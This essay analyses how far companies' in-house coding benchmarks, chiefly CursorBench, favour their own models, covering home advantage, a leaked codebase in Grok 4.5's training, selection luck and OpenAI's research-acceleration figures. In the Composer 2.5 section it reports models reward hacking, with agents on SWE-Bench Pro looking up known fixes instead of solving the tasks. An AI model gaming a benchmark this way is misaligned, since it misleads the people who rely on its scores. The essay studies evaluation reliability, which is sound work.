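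Making an AI judge more consistent takes some work. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says the firm later reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria and had the judge vote five times on each one. It also replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-6 Luna. Consistent verdicts could still favour one company's models, so it would be worth having judges from two companies grade the same answers and comparing the results.

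### Calculating the home advantage

Home advantage is the extra lead a builder's model has on the builder's test compared with its lead on outside tests:

home advantage = (house model − rival, in-house) − (house model − rival, outside)

Cursor's published scores let us calculate this for Composer 2. The in-house test is CursorBench 3, and the table uses two public tests as the outside measure. Nearly all the scores come from runs in Cursor's harness. If Composer's familiarity with the harness adds the same number of points to every test score, it cancels out, and the figures mainly reflect the tasks, the grading and the training.

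| Rival | Composer 2's lead on CursorBench | Lead on SWE-bench Multilingual | Home advantage | Lead on Terminal-Bench | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −3.1 | 0.5 | −4.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.2 | −1.1 | 3.3 | −3.1 | 5.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3.1 | −2.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 12.9 | −0.1 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
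| Kimi K2.5 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 |

Twelve of the fourteen figures are positive. The average is 7.1 points with SWE-bench Multilingual and 5.9 with Terminal-Bench.

Composer 2's 11.8-point difference is weaker evidence that CursorBench favours Composer than it looks, because the same calculation gives GPT-5.4 a difference of 11.3, and OpenAI had no part in building CursorBench. GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5 by 21.2 points on CursorBench and by 9.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench probably spreads models' scores further apart, which increases any strong model's lead over a weak one.

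One way to allow for this is to fit a straight line through the seven rivals' scores on the two tests. Each extra point on SWE-bench Multilingual goes with about 1.7 extra points on CursorBench. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, for which the line predicts 55.7% on CursorBench. Its CursorBench score was 61.3%, which is 5.6 points above the line. GPT-5.2 is 10.2 points above the line and Opus 4.5 is 7.5 below, so Composer 2's gap is within the scatter of models that have no connection with Cursor.

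The Anthropic scores in the Terminal-Bench column come from Claude Code, because Cursor used the official leaderboard for those models. With Anthropic's own figure of 65.4% for Opus 4.6, the home advantage would be 6.8 points instead of −0.6. Terminal-Bench also has only 89 tasks. If two models had different outcomes on 20% of them, the margin of error on the gap between the models would be 9.3 points, before adding any uncertainty from CursorBench. Only the home advantages for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are larger than that.

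Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because the tests measure different skills. A model scores better on CursorBench if it can work out what a terse request means, whereas SWE-bench Multilingual has long problem descriptions and some Terminal-Bench tasks are puzzles, such as calculating chess moves. A model could do relatively well on CursorBench because it is good at understanding programmers, a skill customers want.

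The public scores may also be wrong in ways that differ between companies. If rivals trained heavily on material from public tests, their public scores would be too high and Composer's home advantage would look larger than it is. This is a reasonable worry because OpenAI found memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified in models from three companies, although its audit didn't cover the two tests used here. Composer's public scores could also be too high, which would make its home advantage look smaller than it is.

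### Composer 2.5 inside and outside Cursor

More outside results exist for Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026. On CursorBench 3.1 it scored 63.2%, just behind Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3% when both ran at full effort. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out that Composer led when all three used default settings, with Opus 4.7 at 61.6% and GPT-5.5 at 59.2%. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the default one favours Composer because GPT-5.5 defaults to medium effort. Composer has a much clearer advantage on cost. Cursor lists an average of $0.55 per task for it, compared with $4.37 for GPT-5.5 and $11.02 for Opus 4.7 at full effort.

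The first outside results closely matched Cursor's. In Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026), Composer 2.5 came third on the Coding Agent Index with 62 points, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with 66 and GPT-5.5 in Codex with 65, both at high effort settings. The order was the same on CursorBench, where Composer 2.5 did only about two points better relative to each rival than it did on the outside index.

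Composer 2.5 looked much weaker a month later, after Artificial Analysis replaced one of the index's three tests, a set of hard SWE-Bench Pro problems, with Datacurve's DeepSWE. Composer 2.5 had solved 47% of the SWE-Bench Pro problems but only 16% of DeepSWE. Its index score fell to 52, below GPT-5.5 at 62 and Opus 4.7 at 60, both run at medium effort in Cursor's harness. It had beaten both models in that harness on the original index.

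One possible reason is that Composer 2.5's SWE-Bench Pro results were too high. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores in Cursor's standard setup with scores in a stricter one where agents couldn't look up the known fix. Composer 2.5's SWE-Bench Pro score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop of any model in the study. Artificial Analysis only began checking for this kind of shortcut in August, so the May index may have counted some solutions found this way.

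Jain also ran SWE-bench Multilingual both ways, so Composer 2.5's home advantage can be calculated with several outside tests. In every row below, the models ran in Cursor's harness and the rivals ran at medium effort. At that setting, Composer 2.5 leads GPT-5.5 by 4.0 points and Opus 4.7 by 10.5 on CursorBench 3.1.

| Outside test | Home advantage over GPT-5.5 | Home advantage over Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
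| SWE-bench Multilingual, standard | 0.2 | 8.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, strict | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| Coding Agent Index, June 2026 | 14 | 18.5 |
| DeepSWE alone | 25 | 26.5 |

All eight figures are positive, so they are better evidence of a home advantage than the Composer 2 results. But the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from almost zero to 25 points depending on the outside test. Jain found that Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 points in the strict setup, while GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 and Opus 4.7 lost 1.6, so blocking the known fixes by itself adds about six points to the estimated advantage.

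Task length probably explains a good part of the DeepSWE result. DeepSWE consists of long problems, and Composer 2.5's score also halved when Cursor added long problems in version 4.0 of its own test. This suggests a weakness on long tasks that version 3.1 didn't expose. Even if Cursor had done nothing to favour its model, the 3.1 score would have misled a reader who used it to predict performance on long jobs.

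### Rivals at the top of Cursor's ranking

Any advantage Composer has hasn't been enough to put Cursor's own model first. GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2, and both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat Composer 2.5 at full effort. Claude Fable 5 then scored 72.9% on version 3.1, nearly ten points more than Composer 2.5, and 64.2% even at its lowest effort setting. Anthropic says the result was so good that Cursor's team suspected cheating, but they read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks and found real solutions. Anthropic published that account to promote the model, but the score is also on Cursor's leaderboard.

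Cursor has also published results unfavourable to its own model. Jain's study reports that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and that Cursor doesn't treat the standard score as reliable.

By early December 2026, Cursor's own model was arguably Grok. Cursor announces on its *Composer* page that "Cursor is now Grok Build" and says it is training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. On CursorBench 4.1, Cursor ranks Gemini 4 Neon first with 65.4%, and seven of the top ten entries are Google's. The best Grok entry is 22nd with 48.6%, and Composer isn't listed.

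Grok's low rank rules out a bias large enough to outweigh the differences between it and the leading models, but a smaller home advantage is still possible, because Grok might rank even lower on a neutral test. The table also leaves out OpenAI's latest models, so Google's lead on CursorBench 4.1 doesn't show how its models compare with them. The newest OpenAI model listed is GPT-5.6 Sol, although Artificial Analysis had been using a GPT-6 model as a judge since October.

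## Can training on the company's own work inflate the score?

Training a model on a company's own work can inflate the model's score on that company's test. In July 2026, Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5, which it had trained with SpaceXAI, had an advantage on CursorBench because a copy of Cursor's code had accidentally got into the training data. But a company's work can also affect the score in deliberate ways that are probably good for its customers.

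### Four routes into the score

There are four main routes:

- The model trained on the test's answers, meaning the reference solutions themselves.
- The model trained on the codebase that the tasks come from.
- The model trained on sessions of the same kind. This is training on the test task, which means training on material like the test without using the test items.
- The company used its in-house score to choose the model or its settings, without training on anything from the test.

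All four can raise the score on the existing tasks. They differ in what happens on new ones.

| Route | New tasks from the same company | New tasks from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in training | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |
| Codebase in training | A gain that fades as the code changes | Little gain |
| Similar sessions in training | A gain | A gain where people work in a similar way |
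| Choosing by the in-house score | The gain minus whatever was luck | Only the part that reflects general ability |

Memorising the fix for one bug doesn't help a model fix later bugs. Learning the codebase, including where things are and what the internal names mean, helps with any request about that code but not with work at another company. Practice on similar sessions can teach the model to interpret short requests, which should help wherever people write them.

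*BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes three ways for test information to reach a model. Training and test samples can share a source, training samples can be near-duplicates of test items, or developers can repeatedly measure progress on the same held-out test. A leaked codebase is an example of the first, and choosing by the in-house score is an example of the third. Training on similar sessions isn't necessarily a leak, so it needs a separate argument.

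Standard contamination checks mostly look for copied questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It compared instructions with problem statements and left out the reference answers. This is a careful way to find reused questions, but it would probably miss a leaked codebase, because source files don't contain the engineer's request.

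A leaked codebase can also contain answers. A copy made after an engineer merged a fix includes the reference solution. An earlier copy includes the bug instead, and training on it might even lead the model to treat the faulty version as normal.

### What Cursor disclosed about Grok 4.5

In its March 2026 report on Composer 2, Cursor described its in-house tasks as "completely avoiding train-set contamination". A commentary from the same month, *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, claims only that internal code reduces the risk.

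Keeping code private makes it hard for rivals to train on it, but the company that owns the code can still do so by mistake. Private tasks therefore make contamination less likely overall, but when it happens, it inflates only the score of that company's model, whereas a leak from a public repository may inflate every model's score.

Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Cursor disclosed in a note at the end of *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. It said the exact impact was unclear and left CursorBench out of the launch chart. It also said it had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to CursorBench.

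LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) reports that Cursor's leaderboard for version 3.2 listed Grok 4.5 by 18 July, with an asterisk and a version of the same disclosure. The model scored 66.7% at high effort. In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) compared that score with the new model's 69.9%, but its CursorBench section doesn't mention the snapshot. A reader who saw only that comparison would have no reason to doubt the older score.

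The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) overstated the problem when it claimed that the training set had "memorized the answers". Cursor disclosed that the training data included a copy of its codebase, not of the test, and how many answers that copy contained depends on its date. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the end of the pretraining data. Cursor added new kinds of task twice between March and July, so if the snapshot was part of the pretraining data, engineers probably wrote many of the newer solutions after it was taken. But SpaceXAI also gave the model supplemental training on Cursor data, and Cursor didn't specify which stage included the snapshot.

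The snapshot may also be irrelevant to some tasks. Cursor says CursorBench comes from problems in large codebases "including our own", which suggests that some tasks involve other code.

Outsiders had almost no way to discover this leak, because the code, the test and the training data are all private. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar problem with public coding tests, since developers disclose only part of what many models trained on. Cursor deserves credit for reporting its leak, but readers can't tell how many similar accidents other companies have missed or kept quiet about.

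### How much did the snapshot help?

Scores on outside tests give a rough idea of whether training on the company's own work inflates the score. The table shows Grok 4.5's lead over three rivals in percentage points, with every model at its highest effort setting. The outside figures come from SpaceXAI. SWE-Marathon tests models on very long engineering jobs.

| Test | Lead over Opus 4.8 | Lead over GPT-5.5 | Lead over Fable 5 |
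|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | −3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −6.4 | 0.2 | |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −4.5 | 6.1 | −15.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.0, developers' own harnesses | 6.2 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, one shared harness | −6.0 | −14.0 | −17.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| SWE-Marathon | 3.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

Grok 4.5's lead on CursorBench was larger than its average lead on outside benchmarks by about 5 points against Opus 4.8, 7 points against GPT-5.5 and 3 points against Fable 5. This is consistent with a modest boost from the snapshot. But its lead over each rival varies by at least 12 points across the outside benchmarks, and the CursorBench lead always falls within that range, so nobody would have spotted a problem from these scores without the disclosure.

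The harness could explain much of the difference. Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE when each model ran in its developer's harness, but lost to it on the next version of the test, when both ran in a shared harness. Grok 4.5's score fell by 9 points between the two versions, while the three competing models each gained 3 or 4. CursorBench runs in Cursor's harness, so Grok 4.5 would probably do fairly well there even if it had never been trained on Cursor's code.

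A model that already knows a codebase should need to explore it less, and so write fewer tokens. On CursorBench, Opus 4.8 wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Grok 4.5. The token counts in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) give a ratio of 4.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, so Grok 4.5 used no fewer tokens relative to Opus 4.8 on code it had seen. This is weak evidence, though, because much of what a model writes is reasoning rather than searching.

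Grok 4.6 offers one more comparison. If the snapshot had inflated Grok 4.5's score and not its successor's, the improvement between them should look unusually small on CursorBench. At high effort, the improvements were:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% | 3.2 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 29.4% | 31.9% | 2.5 |
| APEX-SWE | 53.6% | 56.4% | 2.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6% | 61.3% | 4.7 |
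| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7% | 26.0% | 10.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0% | 65.9% | 11.9 |

The average gain on the five outside tests is 6.4 points. If the true gain on CursorBench was also 6.4, Grok 4.5 would have scored 63.5% without the snapshot, so the snapshot added about 3 points. If we use the smallest and largest outside gains instead, the estimated effect ranges from slightly below zero to almost 9 points.

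This estimate could be too low, because Grok 4.6 may have inherited some familiarity with Cursor's code from Grok 4.5. The two models' pretraining data has the same cutoff date, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says the company used Grok 4.5 to write the examples for one stage of Grok 4.6's training. Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model, so it should have inherited less. At high effort, it scored 3.5 points higher than Grok 4.6 on CursorBench 4.0 and 5.8 points higher on DeepSWE. A smaller gain on CursorBench would be expected if Grok 4.6 had kept a slight advantage there, but the 2.3-point difference could easily be chance.

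My best estimate from these numbers is that training on the company's own work inflated Grok 4.5's score by a few points, though this is very uncertain. Subtracting three points would move Grok 4.5 from just above Fable 5 at high effort to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort.

### Finding the right file from memory

Research on public repositories shows how a model might use its memory of a codebase. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models a bug description and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the repository or a list of its files. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time for repositories outside SWE-bench.

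The researchers also gave models the description and the current file, asked them to write the corrected function, and compared the result with the real fix. Up to 35% of five-token sequences matched on SWE-bench, and at most 18% on other coding tests.

A score of 53% on less familiar projects shows how much a model can guess from the description and common file-naming conventions. The other 23 points could come from having seen the repository or the fix, or from differences between the projects. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified later confirmed that models had memorised at least some of the fixes.

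An agent with search tools can usually find the file anyway, so a 23-point advantage in naming files would raise its solve rate by much less. Meta's experiment with context files is probably a better guide, because notes about the codebase stopped helping once the agent had good search tools. Cursor's harness also has such tools, which is another reason to expect the snapshot to have a small effect.

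### Practising on the same kind of work

Cursor removed the snapshot, but it deliberately trains on its users' work. Cursor reports that Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of data on how people and agents interact with codebases and tools. A codebase of ten million lines is roughly 100 million tokens, or about 0.01% of one trillion. Grok 4.6 also received supplemental training on anonymised Cursor data.

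Cursor's engineers also use Cursor. The company doesn't say in its launch post whether it excluded their sessions from this data. If it didn't, the model may have trained on some of the requests that became test tasks, along with their solutions.

Composer 2 is an earlier example of training on the test task. Cursor chose a mix of tasks for the model's reinforcement learning to match the most common uses of its product. Like CursorBench, the mix covered kinds of work that public tests leave out. Later in training, Cursor gave the model more of the tasks that had taken many steps or a lot of reasoning. Cursor never trained the model on the same prompt twice, which limits memorisation of individual tasks but doesn't make the training less like the test.

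Training on data from the same source as a test can greatly raise a model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers whose models take part receive some of these prompts and votes, and can train on them. The researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the same source. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70% arena data.

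Singh and colleagues conclude that developers can overfit to the arena, so that their models improve more with its particular prompts and voters than they do in general. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena and had complained about its treatment there, but the experiment is a straightforward comparison. The experiment may overstate what would happen on a coding test, because a style that voters like can win a comparison of two chat answers but can't make broken code work.

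Access to the data matters too. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They consider this unfair to the other developers. The imbalance is greater for a staff-usage evaluation, because the company that builds it has all the staff's sessions and its rivals normally have none.

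Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested dozens of models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions and tested it again, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared.

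Their explanation is that developers had started to include more exam-style material in training, so the newer models were better prepared for the test rather than more capable overall. This isn't cheating, and it can happen without any test question leaking. But when one model has been trained on similar tasks and another hasn't, the difference in their scores partly reflects that training. Composer and Grok have been trained on Cursor's kind of work, presumably more than most of their rivals have.

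### Choosing a base model with the company's code

Cursor also used its own code to help choose the model that became Composer 2. It tested candidates on how well they predicted text from its internal codebase, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5 after considering these results and how efficiently each model would run.

The measure of prediction was perplexity. A model reads the code one token at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and perplexity is calculated from it:

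perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one third, the loss is 1.10 and the perplexity is 3. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Training on code changes a model's internal settings so that it predicts that code better next time, while measuring the loss on that code for an evaluation leaves the model unchanged. With measurement alone, the only thing that can carry information from the code is Cursor's decision about which model to use. If there were eight candidates, that decision could carry at most three bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of eight, and three bits are far too few for a model to memorise a codebase.

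Cursor's choice of base model could still inflate the score if it favoured a model that happens to suit Cursor's languages and style, but there is little sign that it did. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench 3, while GLM-5, another model with downloadable weights, scored 42.7%. These scores are for the finished models, not the base models Cursor would have compared, but they make it unlikely that Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 for its score on the in-house benchmark.

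Cursor tracked Composer 2's loss on the company's own code while training the model on a large dataset of mostly code. To check whether the loss was a useful guide, Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of this training, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model aren't much evidence, but they give Cursor a reason to track loss that is unrelated to raising its benchmark score.

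### Keeping the version that scores best

A company can inflate a score by trying many versions of a model and keeping the best, even if it trains none of them on its own work. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose a company has k versions that are all equally good, and tests them on n tasks. Any two versions get different results on a fraction d of the tasks. If the versions' luck is independent, the best one will beat their true average by about:

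inflation = c × √(d / 2n)

Here c is the expected maximum of k random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. The square root is the typical amount of luck in one version's score. It contains 2n because the gap between two versions includes the luck in both scores.

If d is 10% and there are 132 tasks, as in Harvest, the highest-scoring of 10 versions would look 3.0 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 27 would look 3.9 points better. This advantage would disappear on new tasks from the same company.

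Some of the gain may be more lasting. A version that is better at the sort of work Cursor's engineers do will stay ahead on their next batch of tasks, but it might not be ahead for customers. Regularly replacing the tasks removes some of the luck, but not the bias toward the staff's kind of work. During Composer 2's training, Cursor tracked the model's performance on CursorBench and another held-out set, and it improved on both. That is mildly reassuring, although Cursor designed both the training and the tests.

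### Is specialised training a fair advantage?

Cursor could reasonably reply that much of the apparent inflation is real skill. Its customers write short requests, work in large codebases and use Cursor's harness. Training on that kind of work makes a model better at it, so a test that removed this benefit would underestimate how well the model works for them. Cursor presents a close match between training and actual use as the main lesson of Composer 2.

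This argument is strong for training on similar sessions, and earlier Composer models provide some support for it. If the training had mainly taught the model Cursor's own habits, one would expect the largest gain on Cursor's own test, CursorBench. But Composer 1.5 improved on its predecessor by only 6.2 points there, compared with 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2 did gain most on CursorBench, at 17.1 points, but it also made substantial gains of 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 on Terminal-Bench.

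However, customers get no benefit from a model's memory of Cursor's retry loop or from a lucky choice among 27 versions. How much they benefit from the model's practice on similar sessions depends on how similar their own work is. A model that learns to handle requests from people who build AI products in TypeScript could be only slightly better for someone maintaining a bank's payment system.

Whether a gain counts as inflation depends on the target population. Meta's engineers would benefit from a model that had learned Meta's codebase, because they work in it every day. If Harvest is meant to predict how useful a model will be to them, a higher score after such training is accurate, provided the model hasn't seen the answers. The same gain would be misleading on a public leaderboard.

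Whether such training inflates the score also depends on what the reader wants to compare. Someone choosing a tool to use as it comes should count the benefit of specialised training, just as they would count the benefit of a good harness. Someone who wants to know which model is more capable in general, or which would do better after training on their own company's work, should exclude that benefit. For this second reader, the results from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are a warning that a large lead can disappear once both models have had the same training.

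### Separating skill from familiarity

The most direct test is to give the model new tasks from a codebase that was absent from its training. The type of work, harness, and grading should match the original test, so that familiarity with the codebase is the main difference. For a Cursor model, the codebase has to come from a company that kept its data out of training, because other customers' sessions may be in the training data.

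A rival model should attempt the same tasks, since work from another company may just be harder. In this invented example, a builder compares its own model with a rival on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | House model | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing in-house tasks | 64% | 52% | 12 |
| New in-house tasks | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| New tasks from an unfamiliar company | 50% | 46% | 4 |

The lead falls by 3 points on new in-house tasks, which suggests that memorised answers or lucky choices inflated it. It falls by another 5 points at the unfamiliar company, which could be due to knowledge of the codebase or training that suits the staff's style of work. The remaining 4 points carry over to people the builder has never worked with.

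Existing results only approximate this test. DeepSWE has new tasks and doesn't use Cursor's code, but its requests and grading are different. CursorBench 4.0 has new in-house tasks, but Cursor also made them longer. On version 3.2, Grok 4.6 at high effort was 2.7 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Max and 0.1 behind Opus 5 Max. On version 4.0, it was 1.3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol Max and 6.2 behind Opus 5 Max. Some familiarity with the old tasks may have helped Grok 4.6 on version 3.2, or the model may be weaker on long tasks. Its score fell by 42%, compared with 33% for Opus 5 Max and 45% for Sonnet 5 Max, so the drop isn't unusual. Grok 4.5, the model known to have trained on the snapshot, isn't on the version 4.0 leaderboard.

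A proper test would need many tasks. If the two models get different results on 20% of them, the 95% margin of error for the change in the lead between two sets of n tasks is 1.96 × √(0.4 / n). To detect the 5-point drop in the example, the builder would need about 615 tasks in each set, more than four times as many as Harvest has. A smaller test could detect a large effect, but the plausible effects of the Grok 4.5 snapshot are mostly smaller.

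## When are a developer's own staff the right people to sample?

A developer's staff are the right people to sample when the claim is about the developer itself. If OpenAI wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own research, its researchers are the target population. Their private codebase and in-house tools belong in the test because the agents have to work with them every day. Testing on another company's code would make the answer less accurate. Meta is in the same position when it uses Harvest to choose a model for its own engineers.

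A company that logs its employees' work can also see most of the target population, which reduces the error in Meng's formula if the correlation stays the same. Suppose it sees 90% of the tasks, agents solve about half of all tasks, and the correlation between a task being visible and being solved is 0.1. The error is then 1.7 percentage points. With the same correlation and only 1% of the tasks visible, it would be almost 50 points.

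The company has to see a task and also judge how it turned out. If it can judge only half of the tasks, the error in the same example rises to 5 points. So the choice of tasks within the company can still distort the result.

### OpenAI's tests from 2025

In 2025, OpenAI used two evaluations built from its employees' work to see how close its models were to doing a research engineer's job. For the first, it took pull requests that employees had written, returned the code to its earlier state, gave the model a description of the change to make, and checked the result with hidden tests. People wrote these descriptions for the evaluation, so the descriptions don't show what an engineer would have typed to an agent. The o3 model solved 44% of the tasks in April.

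The second test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, had 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model received the code and records from the failed or disappointing run and had to work out what went wrong. GPT-5 scored 2% in August 2025, although it was a stronger model than o3.

These scores are far out of date, but the gap between them is still instructive. Both tests came from the same company and addressed the same question, but they used different tasks. One consisted of clearly described code changes and the other of the worst problems the staff had met, and neither was a fair sample of a researcher's weekly work.

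### Judging the requests researchers make

OpenAI has since measured how well agents do on the requests its researchers actually give them. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An AI agent classified past tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

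This method doesn't require a merged change or a fail-to-pass test, so it can include work that Harvest can't, such as watching a training run for problems. But each task needs a clear outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of the tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at half of the rest, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

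The missing tasks are probably not typical. It's easier to tell whether an agent fixed a broken script than whether it drew the right lesson from an experiment. Researchers also told OpenAI later in the year that agents had poor research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Dropping the unclear cases may therefore remove some of the work that agents do worst.

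OpenAI published new figures in November in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

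Counting only unaided successes lowers the success rate substantially. In the September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If 60% of such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% succeeded without help. The September figures aren't directly comparable with November's because OpenAI updated its method, and the September rule about uncertain outcomes may not apply to the November figures.

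The time estimates add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in time estimates affect METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If OpenAI's estimates were off by that much, its two-to-four-hour tasks might take one to two hours, or five to nine.

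Trends seem to hold up better. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Likewise, if OpenAI's estimates were wrong by the same factor in March and October, success would still have risen, but on tasks of a different length than OpenAI reported.

It also matters how OpenAI weights its researchers. EconoTimes reports that in October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Some of that gap may come from more expensive models. But if heavy users also delegate many more tasks, a success rate that counts every task equally will mostly reflect their results, as it would with Cursor's heaviest users.

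### Why did the success rate double?

Agents may have improved, or researchers may have become better at choosing what to give them. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures don't separate these explanations.

Agents' overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and agents always succeeded at those rates. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

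There are signs of a shift in that direction. OpenAI found that agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, notably in monitoring runs and giving technical help. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would probably lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by length accounts for the change in length, but it still puts a three-hour monitoring job in the same group as a three-hour coding job.

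The mix probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Even the large shift in the example adds only 16 points, compared with the 23 that OpenAI reported. The rate for longer tasks also rose, by 22 points. Better agents probably account for a good part of both increases, but nobody can say how much without March success rates for each type of task.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

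Changes in delegation can't explain that result, because nobody chose which task to delegate. But the sample is very narrow, since improving one script towards a measurable goal is only a small part of AI research. METR's design compares two models more cleanly, while OpenAI's data cover much more of what its staff do.

### From completed tasks to faster research

Even a perfect success rate for delegated tasks wouldn't show how much faster the company's research is going. The relevant population for that claim includes work that researchers still do themselves. If agents speed up a share a of the work by a factor of k, the overall speed-up is:

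speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / k)

If agents do half of the work ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If they did that half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced. Limited computing power can also slow research, however quickly agents write code.

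In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) read the November charts of activity at OpenAI as showing that researchers' token use had increased by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Researchers might be running better experiments or waiting for computing power, but neither chart shows which.

Anthropic uses a measure that covers more than delegated tasks. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure weights tasks by human working time. The work it covers is closer to the target population for a claim about the company's research. But Claude supplies some of the ratings, and supervised work might not count as a success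 under OpenAI's stricter rule. The 26% and the 46% therefore don't show which company has automated more.

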